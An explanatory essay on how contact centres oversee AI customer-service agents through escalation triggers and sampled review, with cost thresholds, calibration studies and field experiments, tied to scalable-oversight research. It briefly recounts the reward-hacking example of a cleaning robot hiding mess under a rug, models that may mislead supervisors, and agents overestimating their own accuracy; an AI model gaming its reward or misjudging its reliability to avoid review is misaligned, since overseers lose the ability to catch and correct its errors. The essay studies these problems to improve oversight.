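# Escalation and Sampled Review in Automated Customer Service as a Model for Overseeing AI Agents

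## How contact centres supervise work that nobody can check in full

A contact centre is the part of an organisation that answers its customers' calls, chats and emails. Large centres handle far more conversations than their managers could listen to or read, and this was true long before software could talk to customers. They supervise the work through escalation and sampled review. Escalation passes a live case to a person with more authority or skill. Sampled review scores a subset of finished conversations to estimate quality or find faults.

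Contact centres call their human workers "agents", but software is now called that too, so "representative" is clearer for the person. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that talks to customers and takes actions, such as issuing a refund, without anyone approving each step.

Anyone who deploys many AI agents, in customer service or elsewhere, runs short of human attention. Veiga (2026), in *Customer service shifts toward agentic AI*, reports the analyst Bob Laliberte's view that contact centres are an ideal proving ground for such systems because volumes are large and failures are highly visible. The volumes are certainly large, but the visibility of failures is more doubtful, since a customer who gets a wrong answer may not know it.

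### How much customer service AI handles

Estimates of AI agent use in 2026 depend heavily on what one counts. Surveys that ask organisations whether they use the technology give high numbers. Salesforce's *State of Service*, for example, reports that 66% of service organisations use "agentic AI", up from 39% in spring 2025. Salesforce sells AI agents, and an organisation that tries one on a single task counts as a user.

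Counts of conversations give much lower figures. The research firm ContactBabel surveys contact centres every year, with sponsorship from software vendors. Its *The 2026 US Contact Center Decision-Makers' Guide* (2026) covers 207 American organisations, which handled 18% of web chats without a human, compared with 6% in 2020. *The 2026 UK Contact Centre Decision-Makers' Guide* (2026), also from ContactBabel, reports that chatbots handle 46% of web chats in Britain wholly or partly, a smaller share than the year before.

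Web chat is also a minor channel. In *The Great Contact Center Standoff*, published in Contact Center Pipeline, ContactBabel's director Steve Morrell reported that live telephone calls made up 62% of American inbound contacts at the end of 2024 and web chat 8%. If chat has kept roughly that share, fully automated chats make up between 1% and 2% of inbound contacts. This estimate excludes AI on the telephone, but most telephone self-service in 2024 still used touch-tone menus.

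Companies' spending on AI for customer service is growing faster than customers' use of chatbots. When Gartner (2026) surveyed 199 service leaders in April and May, their AI spending had risen 38% while their total budgets had risen 2%. They still named live chat and phone as their most valuable channels, but expected generative AI chatbots to take first place within two years. Yet a separate survey of 3,566 customers by Gartner (2026) found the use of company chatbots statistically unchanged since 2022, and only 24% of service leaders could show positive financial returns across their uses of AI. Even so, in Roland Berger's *Customer service in the age of AI*, 46% of respondents wanted humans to be the last resort for major complaints or escalations, up from 20% in the consultancy's previous survey.

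### One conversation from arrival to closure

The fullest public account of how a conversation moves through such a system comes from Taobao, the main online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, describe a field experiment there in August 2024 with 647 representatives and 680,676 chats. The AI agent they studied is now two years old, and its successors surely make fewer mistakes, but the path conversations took is typical. Taobao is unusually large, with about 38,000 service workers and up to a million chats a day during big promotions. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a second study of the platform, reports about 400,000 requests a day for after-sales chats alone.

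Taobao had long used a rule-based chatbot to sort customer inquiries by type and pass on whatever it could not resolve. When the company added an AI agent, it made only chats about standardised problems eligible for the agent and sent all others straight to a human representative. Eligible chats made up less than a tenth of the volume.

If the parcel chat is eligible, the AI agent works out what the customer wants, replies to each message and carries out the task. One representative has the chat on a supervision screen and remains responsible for it. Representatives in the experiment had about three chats open at a time, and those who supervised the AI agent still handled ineligible chats themselves. Because they could not watch the agent continuously, Alibaba also ran a monitoring algorithm that flagged chats at higher risk of failure.

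A chat is escalated when the algorithm flags it or the supervising representative decides to step in. A condition that starts an escalation is called a trigger. Among 11,069 chats that the AI agent handled under supervision, the algorithm escalated 44.1% because the request was beyond the system's abilities and 8.6% because the customer had expressed frustration or doubt. Representatives took over another 12.3% on their own judgement. The remaining 35.0% ended without a person taking part. The industry calls this share the containment rate, and it includes these chats whether or not the customer's problem was solved.

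An escalation leads to a handoff, which transfers the chat and any accompanying information to a representative. The representative finishes the case by following written decision trees that set out standard replies and recommended actions. The average chat in the experiment, with or without AI, had seven rounds of messages and about 200 words, and lasted just under eight minutes.

Taobao then invites the customer to rate the service from one to five, but customers rated only 17% of chats. The company could also measure repeat contact, which is when a customer returns about the same issue within a set time. This doesn't require the customer to leave a rating. In 43% of chats, the customer came back within seven days. Some of them presumably just wanted an update on a parcel already on its way, so this figure is a loose upper limit on the failure rate.

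A closed conversation leaves a record that a person may review later, though most likely nobody will. ContactBabel's *Quality & Call Recording* (2026), an extract from its British survey sponsored by a vendor of recording software, reports that 96% of the 215 contact centres record calls, and two-thirds of those record every call. Team leaders and managers do most of the evaluating, and 78% of large operations also have a dedicated quality team. The reviewer marks the conversation against a scorecard, a list of criteria such as whether the representative checked the customer's identity and gave the right answer.

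### What each device can change

Escalation brings in a person while the case is still open. The representative who takes over the parcel chat can order a replacement before the customer leaves, and evidence from Taobao indicates that this can work. When the algorithm escalated a chat because the request exceeded the AI agent's abilities, ratings and repeat contacts did not differ significantly from those of comparable chats that people handled throughout, though the escalated chats took 19% longer.

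But escalation needs a trigger, and a chat can go badly without setting one off. The Taobao chats that ended with no escalation earned ratings 0.86 points lower, on the five-point scale, than comparable chats with representatives. Repeat contacts were no more frequent, so Wang and colleagues attribute the gap more to the AI agent's manner than to unsolved problems. Whatever the cause, no person was in a position to help these less satisfied customers. In a worse case, the AI agent could state a refund deadline that is a month too late, and the customer, unaware of the error, could thank it and rate the chat five stars.

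Only a review of the finished conversation is likely to find that error, and by then the customer has gone. The firm can still write to that customer and put things right, but the finding is mainly useful for later cases. ContactBabel describes the usual routine as a cycle of recording conversations, scoring them, turning the faults into feedback and training, and reporting the results. Firms correct a representative through coaching, and an AI agent by giving it new instructions, correcting its knowledge base or retraining the model. A contributor to the *Contact Centre Technology Report 2026* (2026) from CCMA, the British trade body, advises firms to use reviewers' findings to update the system's knowledge, limits and playbooks every week instead of every year.

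Coaching changes how one representative works, slowly and perhaps not for long, whereas a changed instruction affects every conversation the AI agent has from then on. One well-chosen review can therefore do far more good with an AI agent than with human representatives, but a mistaken correction can also do far more harm.

Reviews help only if somebody acts on them, which is a weak point in practice. Nine in ten of the British contact centres said they had too little time to analyse their quality data, and as many said they had too little time or resources to coach and train. CCMA cites a 2024 survey in which 66% of contact centres still did their quality monitoring in spreadsheets and 12% on paper forms. Review of written contacts is also weaker than review of calls, which is unfortunate because many AI agents work in text. In ContactBabel's survey, 42% of respondents called their evaluation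 of inbound calls very effective. Only 20% said the same of their email evaluation, and a third called it ineffective.

A firm's AI agent might handle 100,000 conversations a month, of which staff can review 2,000 afterwards. The number of cases that reviewers can examine in a given period is the firm's review budget. If a careful review takes a quarter of an hour, including reading the chat, looking up the order and filling in the scorecard, 2,000 reviews would take 500 hours, or the work of about three full-time people. Reviewing everything would take more than 150 people. Each review would last about twice as long as the average Taobao chat, so reviewing every conversation would probably take more staff time than having people answer the customers.

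If a firm handles 100,000 conversations a month and reviews 2,000 of them, the other 98,000 get human attention only if a trigger fires while they are under way. At Taobao's 2024 rates, representatives would have to take over 65,000 of the 100,000, leaving 35,000 that no representative handled. If the firm chose its 2,000 reviews at random, about 700 would come from those 35,000. Nobody would judge the other 34,300, except for the occasional customer who left a rating.

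### Two problems under one name

AI safety researchers encountered a version of this problem when considering how to train AI systems, and called it scalable oversight. The term covers methods for supervising AI systems whose work is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check directly. The early descriptions of the problem are dated but clear.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes a robot that cleans offices. Ideally, its trainers would reward it based on how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody has hours to spend on every training example, so the trainers use quicker signals, such as "does the user seem happy when they see the office?" or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot that learns from these signals may hide the mess under the rug.

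"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests combining a few thorough evaluations with many quick ones. In the most developed version of this idea, the system sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, chosen either at random or by the system itself. It has to learn which easily observed signals predict the thorough evaluation, and under what conditions. The paper proposes a first experiment that reveals the reward on a random 10% of attempts and tests whether the system still learns nearly as fast. The paper also considers having a person approve risky actions in advance, but notes that the system might take too many of them, or take them too quickly, for anyone to judge.

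A contact centre has nearly all of these parts. The customer's rating is the signal that is easy to collect, the scorecard review is the thorough inspection of a fraction of the work, and escalation brings in a person before a risky action is taken. Contact centres also have the problem of poor work that looks good in the measurements. ContactBabel gives the example of a representative who gets through certain calls remarkably fast. The management statistics look excellent until a supervisor listens to the recordings and finds that the representative cannot help these customers and passes them on to colleagues.

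Six years later the emphasis had moved from cost to ability. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) defined the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Supervision had to stay reliable after models passed human level, even when a model knew things its supervisors didn't or was trying to mislead them. No such general systems existed yet, so they borrowed a design called sandwiching from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Researchers pick a task at which the model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts step in only at the end, to judge how well they did.

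Their simplified trial used answer keys in place of experts. Small groups of hired participants answered hard exam questions and questions about a long story they had no time to read in full. They could chat with an AI assistant that was often wrong. With it, they scored about ten percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The result was encouraging but narrow, because the tasks were multiple-choice and four people's answers counted for each one.

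The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) notes that frequent human evaluation costs a lot and that some behaviour is too complex for people to evaluate well. Adding reviewers or choosing cases better helps when there is too much work to check, but does little when reviewers cannot tell good work from bad.

Contact centres have long experience of handling more conversations than they can review, but their reviewers rarely face conversations that are too difficult to judge. Given time, a reviewer can usually establish whether an answer was right, because the refund policy is in writing, the order record shows what happened to the parcel, and the decision tree sets out what the representative should have done. Reviewers may still argue about tone. Someone reviewing an AI agent's work on a large piece of software or a scientific analysis, however, may read every line and still not know whether it is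 correct.

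## How the system decides to escalate

An AI agent may pass a case to a person because the customer asks for one or because one of the system's own triggers fires. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) separates whether a finished conversation warranted a person from whether the AI agent passed it to one. The triggers can err in both directions. An escalation is missed when the agent keeps a case that warranted a person, and needless when it hands over a case that did not.

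Firms are more likely to learn about needless escalations than missed ones. A representative who receives a needless escalation can report that the AI agent should have handled the case alone. No representative sees a missed escalation, and it raises the containment rate just as a correct answer does. A firm that adjusts its triggers mainly in response to staff reports will therefore tend to escalate too rarely.

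### What sets off a handoff

Most firms start by reserving some topics for people, such as fraud or a death in the family. *Manage Fin AI Agent's escalation guidance and rules*, from the software company Intercom, describes two ways to do this with the company's AI agent, Fin. Rules check a data field, such as the issue type that a model has assigned to the conversation, while guidance gives instructions in ordinary language, such as to hand over any customer who mentions a competitor. Either way, a model has to recognise the topic. It may miss a bereavement if a customer asks to change the name on an account and mentions only in passing that her husband has died. Intercom also warns that broad guidance can sharply increase escalations, partly because most customers accept the offer of a person even when Fin could have solved the problem.

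An authority limit is simpler, because it compares a number with a ceiling. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that proposes a refund credit above the firm's limit and so must request a review. If the reviewer's revised amount exceeds a second limit, another reviewer joins. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing arm, recommends setting limits by type of action, with no approval for reading a record, one reviewer for a low-risk change, and stricter approval for financial transactions.

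A system rarely makes a mistake when comparing a payment with a ceiling, but the ceiling may apply to the wrong quantity. Ten £20 credits to the same customer can each pass under a £50 limit though they total £200, and a false statement about a refund deadline involves no payment. A rule may also leave out a channel. Fin's escalation rules from before 20 October 2026 cover only chat and email, so a ceiling that a firm set in September doesn't apply to phone calls until someone adds that channel.

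A confidence trigger fires when the system's estimated chance that its answer is right falls below a set level. In Fin's milder version, the AI agent shows a representative its draft and waits for input instead of handing over the case. Confidence triggers can catch problems that nobody thought to put on a list, but they miss confident wrong answers, such as those based on an out-of-date help page.

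Other triggers are based on repeated failures. Fin offers a person when a customer repeats the same thing across three turns, and Maginative's *How to Build AI Agents* reports that OpenAI's guide for developers also recommends human intervention when an agent keeps failing at a task. It can be hard to decide what counts as a repetition. Under a policy Mazza and Levi use, a case warrants a person once the customer has raised the same unresolved request three times, not counting any message with new information that changes the situation. In one of their examples, a customer asks for a refund on a blender that hasn't arrived, asks again after finding that the carrier has recorded a signed delivery, and asks a third time after checking with everyone at her address. An early version of their software counted three requests. The policy counted only two, because the second message changed the case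 from a late parcel to a disputed delivery. Her case therefore didn't yet warrant a person under this rule, though she might well have wanted one.

Distress triggers fire when a customer's words show anger, frustration or signs of vulnerability. They often fire late. At Taobao, the monitoring algorithm reacted to frustration that had already built up, and Wang and colleagues found that representatives were by then much less able to restore service quality. These triggers can also miss a frightened customer who writes calmly, or fire for one who is furious with the courier but has a question the AI agent can answer. Intercom deliberately lets Fin try to solve an angry customer's problem before offering a person.

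Tool errors are the most mechanical trigger. If a payment service refuses a request or an order database doesn't respond, the AI agent can no longer do what it promised. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes an agent that can stop on failure and transfer control back to the user. However, errors may not reach the escalation rules automatically. Fin's rules cannot read the status codes that web services return, so a firm has to copy the status into a data field before a rule can act on it. A tool that returns the wrong customer's order without an error won't trigger escalation, while a brief outage that a retry would have solved may cause a needless handoff. Shahid and colleagues want systems to record a deliberate decision to abstain separately from a timeout, a failure or a low-confidence answer. This is useful because each needs a different fix.

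A tool failure can block an escalation. Salesforce's *The Art of the Handoff* shows firms how to instruct a voice agent to escalate only after it has collected an email address or opened a case. This saves the representative time, but if the case system is down, an agent that follows the instruction literally will not transfer the caller.

### When a handoff is worth its cost

All these triggers are rough substitutes for a comparison of costs. Let p be the probability that the AI agent's answer is wrong, and L the loss if it is. Leaving the case with the AI agent costs pL on average. Passing it to a person costs c, the value of that person's time, but people make mistakes too. If the person is wrong with probability h, and the mistake does the same damage, escalation costs c + hL on average. It is worthwhile when

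pL > c + hL

Dividing both sides by L gives the threshold:

p > c/L + h

Suppose a representative's time costs £4 per case and representatives are wrong 2% of the time. If a mistake would cost £5, the AI agent should hand over the case only when its chance of being wrong is above 4/5 + 0.02, or 82%. If a mistake would cost £500, the threshold falls to 4/500 + 0.02, or 2.8%. As the cost of a mistake grows, the threshold approaches 2% but never goes below it, because there is no point in paying for a representative who is more likely to be wrong than the AI agent.

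A single confidence cut-off for all topics does not account for L. Many systems could be set to escalate whenever confidence falls below 80%, meaning p is above 20%. The table applies the same £4 and 2% to three invented cases.

| Case | p | L | Average cost if the AI agent answers | Average cost if a person answers | (p − h)L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query about a small voucher | 30% | £5 | £1.50 | £4.10 | £1.40 |
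| Refund on a pair of shoes | 25% | £50 | £12.50 | £5.00 | £11.50 |
| Refund on a laptop | 10% | £500 | £50.00 | £14.00 | £40.00 |

The 80% cut-off handles the shoes correctly but gets the other two cases wrong. Sending the voucher to a person takes £4.10 of effort to avoid an expected loss of £1.50, while leaving the laptop with the AI agent adds £36 in expected cost. Moving the cut-off doesn't help because the AI agent is more confident about the laptop than the voucher, so any level that sends the laptop to a person also sends the voucher. AWS lists applying the same oversight regardless of risk as a common mistake because it either delays routine work or lets serious actions through.

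The last column matters when staff are short. Escalating a case saves (p − h)L before the cost of the person's time, so if all cases take about equally long, the firm should escalate those with the largest savings first. The laptop comes first and the voucher last, the reverse of the order by p. If cases differ in length, the firm should rank them by saving per minute instead. A shortage in effect raises c. If representatives have time only for cases that save at least £12, the threshold for a £50 mistake rises from 10% to 26%, and the AI agent keeps the shoes case.

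L is probably the hardest number to set. A customer who is given a false refund deadline may lose the whole refund, while the firm loses nothing unless the customer finds out and complains. If the firm counts only its own losses, the AI agent will keep many cases that would go to a person if customers' losses were counted fairly. Distress is even harder to express in pounds, which is one reason to always send some topics to a person, whatever the formula gives.

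### Chow's rule and learning to defer

The threshold is an old result with one addition. Engineers who built systems to recognise printed characters and other patterns wanted the machine to be able to decline doubtful cases, which researchers call the reject option. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) traces the standard rule to Chow's work of 1970. The rule gives rejection a penalty between that of a correct answer, usually zero, and that of a wrong one. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for a rejection, the machine rejects a case when its chance of error is at least c, meaning that the probability of the most likely answer is no higher than 1 − c.

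*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a cost of rejection that can vary from case to case, so the cut-off varies too. As a fraction of the loss, that cost is c/L. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a more general version for losses of any size, which is to reject when the expected loss is at least the cost of rejection.

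Neither version contains h. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) explains that Chow's rule is the special case in which whoever receives the rejected case is always right. Learning to defer drops that assumption and includes the human expert's decisions in the cost that the system tries to minimise. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing the problem. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) showed how to use samples of an expert's decisions to train a classifier together with a rejector, which chooses whether the classifier or the expert answers.

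In a contact centre, h should vary with the case as much as p does. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) found that people made fewer errors on some cases and the algorithm on others, and that one could partly predict which. An algorithm that was better on average was therefore not the better choice for every case. Representatives may be much better than an AI agent at working out what an upset customer wants, but worse at applying a long table of delivery charges. For the delivery charges, p − h would be negative, and escalation would make things worse at any value of L. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021) builds this comparison into training by weighing the model's loss against the person's on each case.

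### How far to trust a model's confidence

The formula needs p to be a real probability. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its record, so it is right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. Some errors in p are harmless. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that, with a rejection cost of 0.2 and two possible answers, it makes no difference whether the probability of the chosen answer is 88% or 96%, since both are above the 80% cut-off. An error of the same size can change the decision when a mistake costs £500 and the threshold for p is 2.8%. A model that reports 99% confidence (p = 1%) when the true figure is 91% (p = 9%) will keep a case that it should hand over. When mistakes are expensive, probabilities close to certainty therefore need to be accurate.

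In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that a constant bias in the estimate acts like a shift in the threshold, and that the expected cost grows with the size of the bias. They assume that the person is always right, but the effect is the same when the person is sometimes wrong (h above zero). For example, if an AI agent has a 7% chance of being wrong on a £500 case but estimates it at 2%, it keeps the case at an expected cost of £35, when escalating to a person would have cost £14.

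DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also measured how eight language models choose between acting and escalating. The models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a hotel guest cancelled or a lender approved a loan, and then decided whether to act on the prediction or escalate. Each prompt included a hint giving the accuracy of a simple prediction rule for that kind of case. By varying the hint, the researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time, which was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Under their formula, GPT-5-mini behaved as if a mistake were about twice as bad as an escalation, and GPT-5-nano as if it were eleven times as bad. For two other models, the estimated escalation rate stayed above half even at perfect accuracy. Neither size nor model family predicted these differences, so a firm that replaces its model may change its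 escalation rate without intending to.

Without the hint, the models had to estimate their own accuracy, and they overestimated it in 66% of 304 combinations of model and case type. Averages hid much of the error. GPT-5-mini estimated its overall accuracy at 80%, close to the true 78%, but its estimates were as much as 38 points too low on some loan cases and 27 points too high on some judgements of toxic comments. A contact centre that checks calibration only across all topics combined could miss similar errors on individual topics.

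Telling models how bad a wrong answer is compared with an escalation helped some of them. When the prompt told Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, that a wrong answer was four times as bad as an escalation, its share of correct escalation decisions barely changed, from 62% to 64%. With extended reasoning switched on as well, it reached 79%. Training the model to write out the calculation comparing the two raised its score to 100%, but only when the prompt supplied the model's accuracy. Without that number, the model filled in a made-up figure, and its score fell to about 84%. The calculation is therefore easy to teach, but a reliable p is harder to get. Several of these models were small or dated, and newer ones may estimate their own accuracy better, but the tasks were also much more clear-cut than a customer's complaint.

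Tools can make a model's confidence more or less reliable. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with a search tool on factual questions and with a code interpreter on mathematics. They compared its confidence only on questions that it got wrong in every setting. On one set of factual questions, its average confidence in these wrong answers was 88% without search, 90% with it, and 95% after training to use search well. On the mathematics questions, the code interpreter lowered its confidence in wrong answers, from 97% to 89% on the largest set. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the tools' feedback, because running code gives a definite result, whereas search returns plausible text whether or not it answers the question.

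Customer service uses both kinds of tool. Looking up a policy in a help centre resembles search, while querying the order database is closer to running code. An AI agent may therefore be most overconfident when it explains policy, which is also when customers are least likely to notice its mistakes. Xuan and colleagues cut calibration error by up to 68% by rewarding models during training for accurate confidence as well as correct answers.

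Firms that cannot retrain a model can still correct its scores. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of asking agents for their confidence, and all three gave figures above the actual success rate. The scores were still useful for ranking answers by reliability, which is enough to choose among cases with the same L. Comparing cases across topics, where L differs, requires corrected scores because (p − h)L multiplies the probability by the loss. For each topic, the firm can group reviewed conversations by the model's score and count how many answers in each group were wrong. If 10% of the answers with a score of 95% were wrong, p for that score is 10%.

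This takes a lot of reviews for expensive topics, because at an error rate of 2.8%, 500 reviewed conversations contain only about 14 errors. The firm also has to repeat the reviews when the model or the help pages change. Escalated cases help only if the AI agent drafted an answer before handing over, since otherwise nobody can tell whether its answer would have been right.

Separate thresholds for each topic are worthwhile even if all mistakes are equally serious. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's single threshold is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a different threshold for each class of case.

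### Signals that propose and rules that decide

Some firms do not let the model make the final decision to escalate. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers customers of a financial platform. A language model first reads the customer's message and the conversation so far, assigns the message to one of seven situations, and can signal that a person may be needed. In most cases the system then searches its help articles and checks the customer's circumstances against business rules. A second model call uses the results to decide whether to answer, ask a clarifying question or hand the conversation to a person.

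Ordinary program code makes the final decision on whether to escalate. It counts clarifying questions and requests for handoff, updates the counts after every turn, and applies fixed conditions. A single alarming word is therefore not enough to trigger an escalation, and the model cannot keep asking questions forever. Because the conditions are fixed and the system logs each step, a reviewer can find out afterwards why a customer did or did not reach a person.

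However, the counts depend on how the model interprets the conversation. They reset when the customer moves to a different situation, so a failed attempt to answer a question about fees doesn't count towards a later problem with a withdrawal. If the model wrongly detects a change of subject, a customer who was close to a handoff may have to start again.

After launch, reviewers judged 89.5% of 1,508 conversations correct, compared with 79.0% of an equal number from the older system. Customers reached the two systems by different routes, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of questions they asked. Wu and colleagues also had not labelled enough cases to measure the handoff decisions separately, and the fixed conditions could be too strict or too loose without changing the overall score much.

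Intercom moved in a similar direction for Fin. *To escalate, or not to escalate, that is the question* (Yarullin, 2025) explains that the company first used a large language model to decide whether to escalate, offer the customer a person, or carry on, but found it slow and its thresholds hard to control. Intercom then trained a much smaller model on four million examples to give a probability for each choice. Engineers can therefore adjust the threshold directly, and Yarullin reports that doing so reduced missed escalations. The small model handles about 90% of cases and passes long or complicated ones to a large model. Fixed rules cover a few situations, such as never offering a person twice in a row.

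The small model's decisions were 97.4% accurate, but accuracy is a poor measure of how well a system detects rare events. If one message in twenty needed a handoff, a system that never escalated would be 95% accurate.

### Testing for missed and needless escalations

A better test measures missed and needless escalations separately, or at least includes plenty of both. Mazza and Levi's test set contains 286 customer service conversations: 74 correct escalations, 73 correct decisions not to escalate, 69 missed escalations and 70 needless ones. The task is to judge whether the AI agent acted correctly, so guessing would score about 50%. Given only the written policy, the small model GPT-5.4-nano scored 56% and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 69%, both without extended reasoning. GPT-5.5 scored 89% with extended reasoning.

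Mazza and Levi got better results from the cheaper models by having a stronger one turn the policy into a short program. The program splits the check into two narrow questions and compares the answers. The first is whether the case warranted a person, based on the whole conversation. The second is whether the AI agent connected the customer to one, based on the last reply alone. Opening a ticket for a specialist counts as an escalation, but giving out a phone number does not. This method raised accuracy to 82% with GPT-5.4-nano and 95% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The policy only required counting to three, however, and policies that depend on judgement are likely to be harder to check.

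The British bank NatWest has tested escalation in a setting where a missed escalation could do serious harm. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that questions customers who report suspicious payments and sorts their cases into fraud, scams and disputes. A separate model checks for signs that the chat should end and the customer should go elsewhere, for example to a specialist team's phone line. These include signs that the customer is vulnerable.

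For the sorting task, the bank built about 3,000 simulated customers from transcripts of real phone calls and details of past transactions. The best model improved classification accuracy by 30.6% over the old phone menu system. For handoffs, the bank instead tested set phrases that should trigger each kind. Precision and recall were both above 90% across the main kinds of handoff. Precision is the share of escalations that were warranted, so needless escalations lower it. Recall is the share of warranted escalations that took place, so missed escalations lower it.

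These are good results for phrases the testers chose, but distressed customers may express themselves in ways nobody anticipated. Precision also depends on how common the warranted cases are. Suppose half the conversations in a test warrant a handoff, and precision and recall are both 90%. The system then wrongly escalates one in ten of the conversations that don't warrant one. If it behaves the same way with real customers, of whom only 2% need a handoff, then out of 1,000 conversations it will correctly escalate 18 and needlessly escalate 98, so its precision will fall to about 16%. A bank might reasonably accept that many needless handoffs to avoid missing a vulnerable fraud victim, if it has the staff to take them.

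NatWest also compared its experts' ratings with those of an LLM judge, a large language model that scores conversations against written criteria. The experts and the judge agreed on 79% to 92% of yes-or-no ratings of content, such as factual accuracy and compliance with the rules, although the paper's conclusion gives the lower figure as 76%. They agreed only about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Atreya and colleagues suggest that people check the emotionally difficult cases.

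## What happens after a person takes over

An escalation gives the customer another chance to get help, but the person who takes over has to work with what the AI agent has already said and done. The best evidence on how much that person can repair comes from the August 2024 Taobao experiment, because Alibaba randomly chose which representatives would supervise the AI agent.

### What the experiment compared

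Alibaba split the representatives by employee number. From 15 to 31 August, 302 of them supervised the AI agent, while the other 345 handled every chat themselves. Nobody had the agent in the first two weeks of August. Wang and colleagues compared how each group's results changed between the two periods, so neither a busy sales day nor a lasting difference in skill between representatives should distort the comparison.

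Only 5.8% of the chats were eligible for the AI agent. Ratings of these chats, including those that a person took over, fell by 0.412 points on the five-point scale relative to the control group. The chats also became about 15% shorter. Repeat contacts rose by 2.3 percentage points, which could be chance, but the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant when Wang and colleagues analysed the data by hour instead of by day. The AI agent may therefore have left slightly more problems unsolved.

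The supervising representatives did a little better on their other chats. Ratings of these ineligible chats rose by 0.091 points, and the chats became 1.8% shorter. The gain was small but applied to sixteen times as many chats. Across all chats, ratings rose by a statistically insignificant 0.055 points. A firm that looked only at this overall average would have missed the drop in ratings among customers who dealt with the AI agent.

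### Four ways a supervised chat could end

To find out where takeovers worked, Wang and colleagues matched each of 11,069 supervised chats with a control-group chat, using factors that included the type of problem, how upset and urgent the customer's first message was, and the representative's earlier performance. The table shows the difference between the supervised chats and their matches.

| How the chat ended | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contact (percentage points) | Rating (points) |
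|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm escalated for a technical reason | 44.1% | +21% | +0.4, not significant | −0.007, not significant |
| Algorithm escalated for an emotional reason | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 | −0.928 |
| Representative stepped in | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2, weak evidence | −0.524 |
| No escalation | 35.0% | −48% | −0.6, not significant | −0.858 |

The percentage changes in duration given here differ from those in the paper, which reports logarithmic coefficients directly as percentages. This approximation is close for small effects but not for large ones. For example, a coefficient of −0.646 means that chats with no escalation were 48% shorter, not 64.6%, and the paper's 19% increase for technical escalations should be 21%.

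Emotional escalations had the worst results on every measure. They lasted 50% longer than comparable chats, yet more customers contacted support again and ratings were almost one point lower.

However, if each rating difference is multiplied by its share of chats, about two-thirds of the total loss came from chats with no escalation, because there were four times as many of them as emotional escalations. These chats lost rating points even though neither the algorithm nor the supervisor had seen a reason to step in, which would normally suggest that they had gone better than average. The lack of an escalation is therefore poor evidence that a customer was satisfied.

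The comparison between types of escalation is weaker evidence than the experiment as a whole, because Alibaba randomised representatives, not which chats made customers angry. An emotional escalation is by definition a chat that went badly, while its match in the control group only had to start in a similar way. Some customers would have become just as angry if a person had handled the chat from the start, for instance because the rules didn't allow them a refund. The −0.928 figure therefore combines the effect of the AI agent and the late takeover with the effect of whatever else upset the customer.

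Few customers left ratings, and dividing the chats into four groups leaves even fewer in each. Including matched chats, the estimate for emotional escalations uses 446 rated chats and the estimate for representatives' own interventions uses 418. The standard errors suggest that the gap between −0.928 and −0.524 could be due to chance. The gap of 9.2 percentage points in repeat contacts is much harder to explain by chance. It is therefore fairly clear that problems were solved more often when a representative had chosen to step in than in emotional escalations, but less clear that the customers were any happier.

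### Why late takeovers go badly

Emotional alarms tended to fire late in a chat, whereas technical escalations and representatives' own interventions came earlier. Wang and colleagues argue that this timing affects how hard the representative then tries. A representative who takes over a chat with a calm customer and an unsolved problem can see a way to succeed, but one who takes over after a long, fruitless exchange may decide the case is lost and do the minimum. Wang and colleagues relate this to learned helplessness, the psychological theory that people stop trying when they have come to expect that effort won't change the outcome.

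They tested the idea by examining what representatives wrote after taking over. Representatives sent an average of 8.9 messages in emotional escalations, 10.0 in technical escalations and 9.9 when they had stepped in on their own. A language model classified them as taking the initiative, for example by explaining something unprompted or following up, in 44% of emotional escalations and 57% of the other two types. It also scored the messages on a scale from one to three. The solutions representatives offered scored 1.71 in emotional escalations and 1.86 in the other two types. Their efforts to find out more scored 1.47 in emotional escalations, 1.57 in technical ones and 1.60 when they had stepped in on their own. Empathy was about the same in all three.

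These differences all point towards lower effort, but they are modest. Representatives accounted for 43% of the rounds in emotional escalations and 65% in technical ones. This is the most striking difference in the paper but probably the least informative, because the representatives' share falls automatically when they take over late. The number of rounds they contributed barely differed, at 5.1 and 5.5 respectively. Their replies were only about a second slower in emotional escalations, which could be chance.

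The content scores have a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues instructed the model to give low marks when a chat contained little evidence, so fewer messages alone could lower the scores. A representative who arrives late may also have less to ask, because the AI agent has already collected the details and offered the standard remedy. Low effort is a plausible explanation for the poor results, but a late takeover could produce much the same pattern even if the representative tried as hard as ever.

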